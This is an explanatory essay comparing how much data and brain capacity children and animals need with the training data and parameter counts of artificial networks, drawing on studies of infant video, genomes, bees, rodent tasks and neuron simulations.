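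Both versions depend on where along the visual pathway we count the bytes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. They assume a million fibers, 50 pulses per second in each when the eye is strongly stimulated, and two bits per pulse. *The restless brain* gives about a million bits per second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The table converts these rates into totals for 16,000 waking hours. The last row uses Zheng and Meister's estimate of how much information people act on.

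| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age four (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Both optic nerves at full capacity | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| LeCun's 2026 estimate | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Choices in behavior | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ |

The totals differ so much because most visual input is redundant. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives almost the same image over and over. LeCun accepts this, but replies in Le's notes that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. This kind of learning trains a network to predict one part of its input from another, which works only if the parts are related.

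A byte of video carries less information than a byte of text because video is more redundant, though LeCun is right that a learner can't predict anything in pure noise. Text can be compressed too. Zheng and Meister give about one bit per English character, so two-byte tokens of about four characters would shrink roughly fourfold. Even after that compression, the internet's text is several hundred times larger than a four-year-old's visual experience, if we count only the visual signal that reaches the cortex.

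### Learning without sight or hearing

People born blind get no useful visual data, yet they learn to speak, read by touch and reason as well as sighted people. General intelligence therefore doesn't require the visual data that makes up most of LeCun's total. The two auditory nerves have only about 60,000 fibers, so at the same rate per fiber, hearing would deliver about 3 percent as many bytes as sight. But blind children also handle objects and move through space, so their development doesn't show that language alone is enough.

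Deaf children whose parents sign to them reach the main milestones of language at about the same ages as hearing children. Deaf children who have no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar. Having a language early seems to matter much more than whether a child hears it or sees it. People who are both deaf and blind provide less evidence, because many could see or hear at first. Helen Keller, who graduated from college, could do both until she was 19 months old.

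According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Ev Fedorenko's lab has found that adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage, can still think logically and plan strategies. But they had language while growing up, so this is evidence about using intelligence rather than acquiring it.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate from behavior how much information people use. A skilled typist types ten characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. A champion who memorized a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second, because the cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements. Rates for other tasks range from 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects.

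The estimate counts only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses the same key slightly harder. The text stays the same, so the extra force adds nothing to the rate.

A person who absorbed 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. That is a third of Byrnes's ceiling for what a brain learns. But Zheng and Meister's limit holds only if people learn almost nothing from the rest of what they see.

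One objection to the word count is that the brain also adapts unconsciously to millions of images. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Even if their brains adapted completely, the change amounted to only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the average angle of edges is unusually simple to learn. Learning to recognize a thousand kinds of object, or to predict how cloth folds, should take far more information.

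A learner may also have to observe much more than it keeps. A typist ignores the texture of the paper, but had to learn at some point that it doesn't matter. Ten bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people use information in a task, but a poor estimate of how much experience they needed to learn it. LeCun's figure errs on the high side because it counts every signal, whether or not the child learned anything from it. The two methods leave a range of about 70 megabytes to 100 terabytes by age four.

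### Networks trained on an infant's view

Researchers can test what can be learned from a child's surroundings by training a network on video from a small camera worn on the child's head. These cameras capture most of what children look at. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites evidence that 80 percent of children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the image's center.

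One such collection, SAYCam, contains about 480 hours of video from three children between 6 and 32 months old. Each child wore the camera for about two hours a week, which is less than 3 percent of their waking time. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that trained a neural network on 61 hours of recordings from one of these children. The network learned to give similar codes to a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment. In the test, it had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It did well on 22 categories from the child's surroundings and modestly on 64 categories from outside them.

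Vong and Lake then trained separate networks on each of the three children's recordings, using automatic transcripts of the speech. Each network learned to match words to objects, and the results varied more with the recordings than with the network design. A network can therefore learn some common nouns from a few hundred hours of recordings or less.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) set a broader test that includes nouns, adjectives and grammar. They trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of video from BabyView, a collection recorded by 31 children. One kind matches images with text, and the other generates text from images. The study compared training on the infant video with training on similar amounts of other material.

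| Training material | Matching network | Generating network |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Infant video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional video | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned images, 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2% | 50.9% |

Captions describe the picture they accompany, whereas a parent may be talking about dinner while the child looks at a shoe. Lin and colleagues measured the match between words and images on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.916 for the captioned images and 0.012 for the infant video. Shuffling more of the captions steadily lowered the networks' scores, which supports their explanation that poor matching limits the networks' performance.

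It may not be the only problem. The matching network still scored 61 percent when three-quarters of the captions were shuffled, well above its score with infant video. Cluttered or blurred views and transcript errors might also make learning harder. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports a 35 percent word error rate for automatic transcripts of BabyView, although Lin and colleagues used different software.

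Video did not help the networks learn language from fewer words either. The matching network's text component scored 72.4 percent on language tests before training with infant video and 71.4 percent afterward. Even so, children may well use what they see to learn grammar.

Su, LeGris and colleagues tested physical understanding instead of language in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). They used V-JEPA, a network that predicts an abstract description of missing video instead of every pixel, which is the approach LeCun prefers. In each pair of test videos, one showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing. The network passed if its predictions were less accurate for the impossible video.

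After training on 472 hours of SAYCam, the network scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. A larger version trained on 1.73 million hours of video scored 52 percent, while people score 96 percent. The larger version's training video lasts over 100 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, so the amount of visual data can't by itself explain why children understand physics better. Su and colleagues warn that this scoring method is sensitive to noise. According to The Next Web, LeCun says his new company's video models already detect impossible events, but these may be different models, given easier tests.

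### Choosing what to learn from

A recording can't show a network what would have happened if the child had reached for a different toy. Su and colleagues suggest that children learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see. Lin and colleagues list action, pointing and gaze among the things their networks lack. Neither group tested these ideas.

*Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) summarizes a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues in which children learn language quickly because of how they learn, not how much they hear. The child's own activity is central to it. When a baby has crawled to a new toy, put it in their mouth and pointed at it, the baby is ready to learn the toy's name, and a parent who notices can say it. The framework offers an explanation based on earlier research, but it doesn't measure how many fewer words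 children need to hear as a result.

Researchers have tested parts of this account. In a study that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes, 144 babies looked longer at new cartoon animals than at familiar ones, as a model of efficient exploration predicted. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft. The team, which included the psychologist Alison Gopnik, found that people who visited more varied situations and gained more influence over the game world also made more progress. This is a correlation, so skill at the game might have produced the variety and influence.

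Social learning is harder to measure because researchers have to follow two people at once. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu does this in a laboratory built like an apartment, with nearly 30 cameras. The baby and the parent both wear eye trackers, which can show whether the parent names an object while the baby is looking at it.

Good evidence suggests that children choose much of their experience, but none of these studies tests whether choosing it could reduce the data they need by a factor of 10,000 or more. A direct test would give two otherwise identical learners the same amount of experience and let only one of them choose it.

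### What fits in a genome

Unlike most artificial networks, children also start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so stores two bits, which makes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this with the information needed to list every connection in a brain. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Listing 10¹⁴ connections therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. Some small animals have genomes large enough to list all their connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of every possible connection among a worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome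 can hold 200 million.

People must therefore inherit something much more compact than a list of connections, such as rules for wiring neurons, rules for changing synapses, and biases toward noticing or learning certain things. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbors", can wire a grid of any size. Zador describes how inherited structure and learning work together. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest but still have to learn each new place, and babies can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

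Shuvaev and colleagues tested how well a compact description can specify a working network. They partly trained a large network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to predict the strength of each connection from labels for the two neurons it joins. They used these predictions as the large network's starting strengths in the next round and repeated the cycle. The table shows the large network's accuracy with the final predicted strengths and no further training.

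| Task | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network kept nearly all of its performance on a video game at about 3,500-fold compression. These results make it plausible that a short genome can provide complex inborn skills, although the brain would need far greater compression.

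The head start did not make later learning faster, however. The photograph network began further along the same learning curve. A network that inherited its connections from the digit task learned to recognize clothing more slowly than one with random connections. Inheritance helped with a new task mainly when the first layers, which detect simple visual features, came from the genomic network. With one such layer, a network learning to read house numbers reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 passes with an uncompressed copy of that layer.

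Children are not born knowing English or the rules of board games, so inheritance can explain their data efficiency only if it helps them learn new things faster. The inheritance in these experiments did so only to a limited extent. Engineers can also build useful assumptions into a system by hand. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that one system with a built-in method for inferring other agents' goals passed 98 percent of a set of tasks based on infant development. Its designers built it for a competition on such tasks, so the score doesn't show that it could learn unrelated skills quickly.

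### Whether to count evolution's search

Zador suggests that training an artificial network plays the role of both evolution and childhood learning, and that it might just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning. On this view, a fair comparison between a child's data and a model's would count the experience of the child's ancestors as well as the child's own. Zador estimates that evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, which would be far more data than any model's training text.

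Whether to count evolution's search depends on what we want to know. It matters if we're asking how hard it would be to find a design that learns like a child, because engineers might have to repeat some of the search. Token counts also leave out engineers' own abandoned designs and failed training runs. But the minimal amount of data is the amount a learner needs once a good design exists. To estimate that, we should count only what evolution passes on, which can't exceed 750 megabytes no matter how many animals lived and died.

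Even if we add the whole genome to 100 million words at two bytes each, the total is less than one gigabyte. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens take up 30 terabytes at the same rate, more than 30,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because a genome is the result of a search and so is more like a design than training text. A genome also needs a living cell to carry it out, and the total leaves out the senses. Still, evolution can't have made up the difference by storing a huge number of facts in each child. If evolution explains why children need so little data, it must have given them something compact, such as a better way of learning.

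The inherited abilities that help infants learn language may not be specific to language. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks evolution prepared infants for general problems of reasoning and learning that living things have faced throughout their history. If so, more text might be an inefficient substitute for that preparation.

### Knowledge that arrives in words

The words a child hears also pass on discoveries that took people a long time to make. A ten-year-old may know that germs cause disease, that the Earth orbits the Sun, and how to write any whole number using only the digits 0 to 9. People with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone worked these things out. A child can learn each of them from a short explanation, and the word count includes that explanation but not the work that led to it.

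Language models benefit from the same work. The title of a 2025 article in *Science* by Gopnik and three colleagues describes large AI models as "cultural and social technologies". According to the Templeton Foundation, Gopnik prefers to compare AI to stone soup rather than to a golem, the clay creature of legend that escapes its maker's control. In the stone soup folk tale, travelers offer to make soup from a stone, and the villagers provide all the real ingredients.

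Culture can't easily explain why children need fewer words than models, since models receive far more of it. It matters more when the human brain is used as an upper bound on the scale that general intelligence requires. Human abilities show what a brain of that size can do after other people have taught it, and a system of the same size learning alone might have to rediscover thousands of years of knowledge before it could do as much.

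## Ranking artificial networks against animal brains

People often match artificial networks to animal brains by size, and the matching animal depends on what they count. *Chapter 8 Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, from an AI textbook, compares parameters with neurons, which puts the largest networks of 2022, with about 100 billion parameters, level with a human brain. Holloway's *Biological Inspirations for Deep Learning* compares a network's units with neurons, which puts the networks of the time at about a million, level with a honeybee. Comparing parameters with synapses makes more sense because both are adjustable, and it puts them near a hedgehog.

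### A model worth 175 bees

A half-joking online post from 2023 proposed the bee as a unit of network size, equal to a billion parameters. Its arithmetic has three steps:

1. A honeybee's mushroom bodies contain about 170,000 neurons, which the post reduces to 140,000 because the counting method tends to overcount.
2. Each neuron has about 7,000 synapses.
3. Multiplying the two gives 980 million synapses, or roughly a billion.

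GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which is about 175 times the number of synapses in a bee's brain and about the same as the number in the forebrain of a hedgehog or a quail. The human neocortex has 140 trillion synapses, about 140,000 times as many as a bee's brain.

The neuron counts for bees, quails and hedgehogs come from measurements, but the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron comes from the human neocortex. The post justifies using it for other animals on the grounds that mice and humans have similar numbers of synapses per neuron, but that is little evidence about birds or insects. The post had no neuron count for chinchillas, so it used a synapse estimate for rabbits.

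Even the bee count is doubtful. The figure of 170,000 neurons is slightly less than half the 368,000 Kenyon cells in another published count, so it may cover only one of the two mushroom bodies. With 368,000 neurons, a bee would have 2.6 billion synapses at 7,000 per neuron or 0.37 billion at 1,000 per neuron, so the unit is uncertain by a factor of about seven.

### The largest networks of late 2026

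The largest networks that anyone can download come from China. In July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion (财新网, *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version with further training, was still the largest open model when it came out in October (刘, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, 2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't place them on the scale. But the open models are not far behind in ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones, and put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

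The table uses the post's figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron to convert parameters into neurons.

| Network or brain | Parameters or synapses | Bees | Equivalent neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 | 25 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 | 230 million |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 | 400 million |
| Human neocortex | 140 trillion | 140,000 | 20 billion |

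By this measure, K3 is about the size of an ostrich's pallium, which has 416 million neurons. If bird neurons have only 1,000 synapses each, K3 is equivalent to 2.8 billion neurons, more than twice as many as in a raven's pallium. K3 has about 2 percent as many parameters as the human neocortex has synapses.

These models can do things that no ostrich or raven can. Kimi K3 scored 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Moonshot's description of *Kimi K3*, close to the best closed models on the list. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks done by typing computer commands, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Models from the leading laboratories have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, but we don't know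 their sizes, so we can't tell how many parameters such proofs require.

Animals of the same rank do things that these scores don't measure. An ostrich can run across ground it has never seen, find food there and escape predators. None of the tests on Moonshot's list involves moving a body, and Moonshot built K3 mainly for programming, reasoning and office work.

### Why one number is misleading

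K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7 percent, for any one token. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and for each token the model selects 16 of them, along with two that it always uses. K3 would rank below GPT-3 by active parameters, since GPT-3 uses essentially all of its parameters for every token.

The total parameter count is the better measure of capacity, because an expert that is idle for one token may store information used for the next. Most of a brain's synapses are also inactive at any given moment. The active count is more useful for estimating computation. At about two operations per active parameter, K3 needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, that is 10¹³ operations per second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain.

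The cortex can also store information in which neurons are connected, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. In a dense layer of an artificial network, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the existence of a connection carries no information. Identifying one of 20 billion neurons takes about 34 bits, and the strength of the synapse adds perhaps 4.7 bits. K3 stores most of its parameters at about 4 bits each, so a synapse could hold up to ten times as much information as one of K3's parameters. The real advantage must be smaller, because a neuron can reach only some of the others and genes determine part of the wiring.

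In vision, the difference can be reversed. Many image networks slide a small filter across the whole picture, using the same parameters at every position. With 32 × 32 positions, each parameter replaces 1,024 connections. A brain can't copy a synapse's strength across the visual field, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the scene. Language models also reuse their parameters for every word, but this gives them less of an advantage because a brain also reuses its synapses from one word to the next.

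*Parameter vs Synapse?*, an online discussion, suggests measuring the exchange rate between parameters and synapses by finding how many parameters a trained network needs to match a retina. This would be a good test because the first layers of image networks detect edges much as the retina seems to. But it would give the exchange rate for only one task, and that task particularly favors reused parameters.

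### More powerful parameters or different jobs

There are two ways to explain how a network with 2 percent of the human synapse count can answer graduate-level science questions. One parameter may do the work of many synapses, or people may use only a small part of the cortex for such questions and the rest for other jobs. A simple formula shows how the two explanations trade off:

k = P / (f × N)

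Here P is a number of parameters that is enough for the task, N is the number of synapses in the neocortex, and f is the fraction of those synapses that people use for the task. With K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and 140 trillion synapses, k is 0.02 / f. One parameter is therefore equivalent to 50 synapses if people use the whole neocortex, and to one synapse if they use only 2 percent of it. Nobody has measured f. A smaller network might also do the task as well, which would make k lower.

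The formula makes very high values of k hard to believe for this kind of task. At 10,000 parameters per synapse, one of the rates that Wright and colleagues' figures imply, people would have to answer science questions with only 280 million synapses, or about 40,000 cortical neurons. Even at 10 parameters per synapse, they would use only 0.2 percent of the neocortex.

K3 can answer these questions with 2.8 trillion parameters, so that number is an upper bound on the scale they require. K3 may succeed in a different way from people, by relying on far more text than anyone could read. If so, it would be wrong to say that its parameters do the same work as synapses, but the upper bound would still hold because it depends only on whether the network can do the task.

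The two explanations lead to different predictions about animals. If parameters are more powerful than synapses at everything, a network should beat an animal of equal rank at the animal's own tasks. If the difference comes mainly from the tasks each is used for, the network's advantage should shrink or disappear on the animal's tasks. Testing this requires giving networks and animals the same task.

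### Bees and image classifiers

In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, guicost, then an intern at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared the computation that bees and a neural network use to recognize pictures. The bee results came from a 2004 experiment in which bees flew past a sample picture and then chose among four others. During training, they earned sugar water by choosing the picture identical to the sample. In the test, they had to choose a different picture of the same kind, such as another landscape or star-shaped flower. They were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

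guicost compared the bees with a network that learns categories from one example each and then chooses correctly among five categories 72.8 percent of the time. The bees' score would be equivalent to about 55 percent with five choices. The bees' task may have been harder, because two of the four categories were similar flowers.

The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ operations per picture. For the bee, guicost applied Carlsmith's method to published figures of a million neurons and a billion synapses. Counting only the mushroom bodies, which occupy a third of the brain, guicost got 4 × 10⁹ operations per second. At five seconds per choice, the bee uses 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, a thousand times as many as the network.

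Much of this gap may come from the assumptions. The five seconds are a guess, and a bee that decided in half a second would use a tenth as much computation. About three-quarters of the bee's total comes from working out when each neuron fires, the part of the method Carlsmith was less sure about. The estimate also includes all the computation in the mushroom bodies, which bees use for many other things, while the network can only classify pictures. One commenter suggested reducing the factor of 1,000 to about 20 for this reason. Another noted that the comparison omits the computation used to train the network.

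Bees did better in another respect, extending the rule to new pictures of the same kind even though their training rewarded only exact matches. Each bee had earned about 80 rewards before testing began, while the network had first trained on many other labeled pictures. Bees were no better with flowers than with landscapes, even though evolution may have given them a head start in recognizing flowers.

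An insect's wiring may also help it learn from few examples. *Putting a bug in ML* (2018) describes a computer model of the circuit that moths use to learn smells. Given only 1 to 10 examples of each handwritten digit, the model learned to read digits better than standard methods did, including ordinary neural networks. The exchange rate can therefore depend on the amount of training data as well as the task.

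### Mice, language models and learning agents

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 language models on nine tasks that researchers use with mice and rats. The tasks included mazes, a box with levers and a test of remembering a symbol after a delay. In the radial maze, food lies at the end of four of eight arms, and the animal or model has to remember which arms it has already visited. The models saw each scene as a grid of text characters and could step forward, turn left or right, or stay put. Nobody told the models the goal, so they had to discover it from rewards.

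| System | Parameters | All nine tasks | Radial maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 38% | — |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not published | 87% | 100% |
| Rodents (approximate) | — | 79% | 70% |

A mouse's cortex has about 14 million neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or some 100 billion synapses in total, so the 72-billion-parameter model ranks close to a mouse. The model did worse than the rodents overall and failed the radial maze completely, which counts against the idea that a parameter is worth many synapses at every task. Size was not the main obstacle, because the much smaller Qwen model did at least as well.

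Claude Opus 4.7 passed the rodent average, but most of the closed models did badly in the shuttle box, where an animal learns to move to another compartment when a signal warns of a shock. Rodents do this about 70 percent of the time and one Qwen model managed 95 percent, while most of the closed models scored between 10 and 40 percent. Bugaud suggests these models were too cautious about acting early. He attributes the closed models' overall advantage to training rather than parameter count, but this is hard to establish without knowing their sizes.

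The comparison with real rodents is very rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published experiments in which the animals had several training sessions, and the models were scored on the best of three ways of displaying each task. One display showed the whole maze from above, including a platform that is hidden from real mice. One model's score ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending on settings such as how many moves it made at a time. The models also didn't have to control muscles or interpret smells and noises, which is a large part of what a mouse has to do.

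*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared the movement of real mice in an arena containing a predator to that of software agents that learned by trial and error in a simulation of it. A mouse avoided the predator after a single blast of air, while the agents typically needed several. The mice often waited, watched and kept close to walls, whereas the agents took direct routes and explored only 21 percent of the space on average. Mice inherit a tendency to stay near walls, while the agents had to learn everything from rewards, so the result is better evidence of how much experience each needs than of how large a network the task requires.

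A small network can do well at tasks designed with mice in mind. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes a two-layer network that won the 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition's contest for coping with visual changes.

These comparisons support a mixture of the two explanations. Artificial networks can recognize pictures with less computation than a bee seems to use, but a network that ranks about level with a mouse has no clear advantage at a mouse's tasks. No single conversion rate between brains and networks fits both results, so an animal's rank on the synapse scale is a poor guide to what a network of the same size can do.

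### Forecasts that used the brain as a yardstick

Some forecasters have nevertheless used the brain to predict when machines will match people. In 1998, Hans Moravec used his retina-based estimate of about 10¹⁴ operations per second to predict that affordable computers would reach the brain's power in the 2020s. High-end graphics cards now run at about that speed, so his hardware forecast held up well. However, *Parameter vs Synapse?* objects that he compared the retina with programs written by hand, which may need far less computation than networks that learn to do the same job. Computers passed 10¹⁴ operations per second before anyone had software that could use that power to match people.

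Holloway's book suggested that networks might match people on all human tasks once they approached 100 billion neurons. K3's experts contain roughly 250 million units in total, about a four-hundredth of that number. If a unit counts as a neuron, networks have reached human level on many tasks, though not all, with far fewer neurons than the book suggested.

The most influential forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra made several guesses about how much computation it would take to train an AI that could match people. Some started from the computation in a human brain, and one counted all the computation in every animal brain throughout evolution. She averaged the guesses, weighting them by plausibility, and calculated when developers would have that much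 computation. Her median date was in the 2050s, which the review considers about twenty years too late.

The largest error in Cotra's forecast was its estimate of algorithmic progress, which was unrelated to brains. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but later data showed efficiency tripling each year. Together with growth in spending and computing power, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold, which cuts the time needed for a trillionfold increase from about 22 years to about 12. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of Cotra's model gives a date of 2030.

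Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the brain-based guesses and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten replies that progress has so far come mostly from scaling up existing methods, as Cotra assumed, but accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

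His distrust of the brain-based guesses is harder to assess. In Cotra's original model, guicost's finding that a network needed a thousandth of a bee's computation moved the median date from about 2050 to 2035, although guicost recommended moving it only to 2045. Computation is growing 10.7-fold per year, so a 1,000-fold error in Cotra's estimate of the computation required changes the date by only about three years. Even if AI matches people by 2030, therefore, that won't show the estimate was right.

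## What a single neuron computes and how brain hardware differs from chips

Matching parameters to synapses one for one assumes that a neuron does about as much as a unit in an artificial network. A unit does very little:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. If a biological neuron does much more than this, a network might need many parameters to replace each synapse. Differences in hardware could reduce that number, because a chip is much faster and more precise than brain tissue.

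### Branches that compute

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the branches that carry signals toward the cell body. In pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, inputs to the same branch can strengthen each other. Many of their synapses have NMDA receptors, which let in much more current when the voltage in the branch is already high. A few inputs therefore have a small effect, but enough of them together can set off a large local pulse. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simulated human neuron can produce about 25 of these pulses independently at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

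Some human dendrites also produce calcium pulses that are strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is larger. Such a branch can respond to input A alone or input B alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). A standard unit that fires above a threshold can't do this, because if each input alone reaches the threshold, the two together must exceed it.

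Researchers have long compared a neuron to a small network. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study in which a model needed two layers of artificial units to predict how often a simulated pyramidal neuron fires. The first layer represented the dendrites and the second the cell body.

### Training a network to imitate a neuron

In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London set a harder test, predicting the exact millisecond of each pulse. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, they built a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it many patterns of input and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input, adding layers until the predictions were good enough. This took five to eight layers, more than the three or four Beniaguev had expected, and about 1,000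 units in most cases.

"Good enough" meant an AUC of 0.991. The AUC is the probability that the network rates firing as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the neuron fired than in one when it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here because a neuron that fires once per second is silent in 99.9 percent of milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be 99.9 percent accurate.

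Much of the difficulty of imitating the neuron came from its NMDA receptors. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reports that a network with one hidden layer could do it once the team removed these receptors from the simulation. A single unit could imitate a much simpler model neuron that only sums its inputs and fires at a threshold.

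London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's size and its complexity isn't simple, so the 2021 result doesn't mean that one neuron is as complex as 1,000 artificial ones, although people often summarize it that way. His team shared its code so that others could look for a network with fewer layers.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller network that imitates the same simulated neuron. The neuron has 1,278 inputs, and all the networks in the table reached roughly the 2021 standard.

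| Network | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 network | 10 million | 7,800 |
| Standard network with memory | 266,000 | 208 |
| New design | 53,000 | 41 |
| New design with branches | 8,104 | 6 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 4 |

The 2021 network had no memory, so it had to reprocess a stretch of past inputs for every prediction. The new design keeps up to about 20 running values that gradually fade, much like voltages in a neuron. The version with branches also adds up neighboring inputs before combining them further. This requires knowing which inputs are neighbors on the real dendrites, and performance fell when the designers ignored that information.

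The number of parameters used to imitate the same neuron fell by a factor of almost 1,900. A successful imitation therefore sets only an upper bound on the parameters needed to do what the neuron does, and the first such bound can be far too high.

### Human neurons and rat neurons

In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* published a comparison of human and rat neurons that reversed the 2021 method. Instead of enlarging a network until it succeeded, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier version of the study, kept the network at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it could imitate different neurons. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, based on the shapes of real cells. Each neuron received random inputs in 12,000 simulations of ten seconds, at rates that made it fire about once per second. The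 team then converted the network's AUC into a complexity index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9, so a higher index means the neuron is harder to imitate. The index averaged 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons. According to *FCI neuron TCNs*, the study's data release, the lowest human index (0.31) was above the highest rat index (0.25).

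The formula makes a small difference look large. The two averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so an index of 0.38 doesn't mean that a human neuron computes 1.7 times as much as a rat neuron with an index of 0.22. All the human neurons passed the 2021 standard of 0.991, although the network had only 384 hidden units. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the newer simulations left out some of the ion channels that make dendrites more active.

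The total surface area of the dendrites explained 74 percent of the variation in the index. The index also depended on the synapses. Human synapses have more NMDA receptors than rat synapses, and those receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Giving the simulated neurons either feature alone raised the index slightly, but giving them both raised it much more.

Some of the difference may reflect the number of synapses. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that human neurons in the upper layers of the cortex average 11.6 millimeters of dendrite, compared with 5.5 millimeters in rodents. Aizenbud and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every thousandth of a millimeter of dendrite, so neurons with longer dendrites also had more synapses. A comparison by synapse count already includes this advantage. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant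 of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, also found that inputs combine by similar rules in human and rodent neurons.

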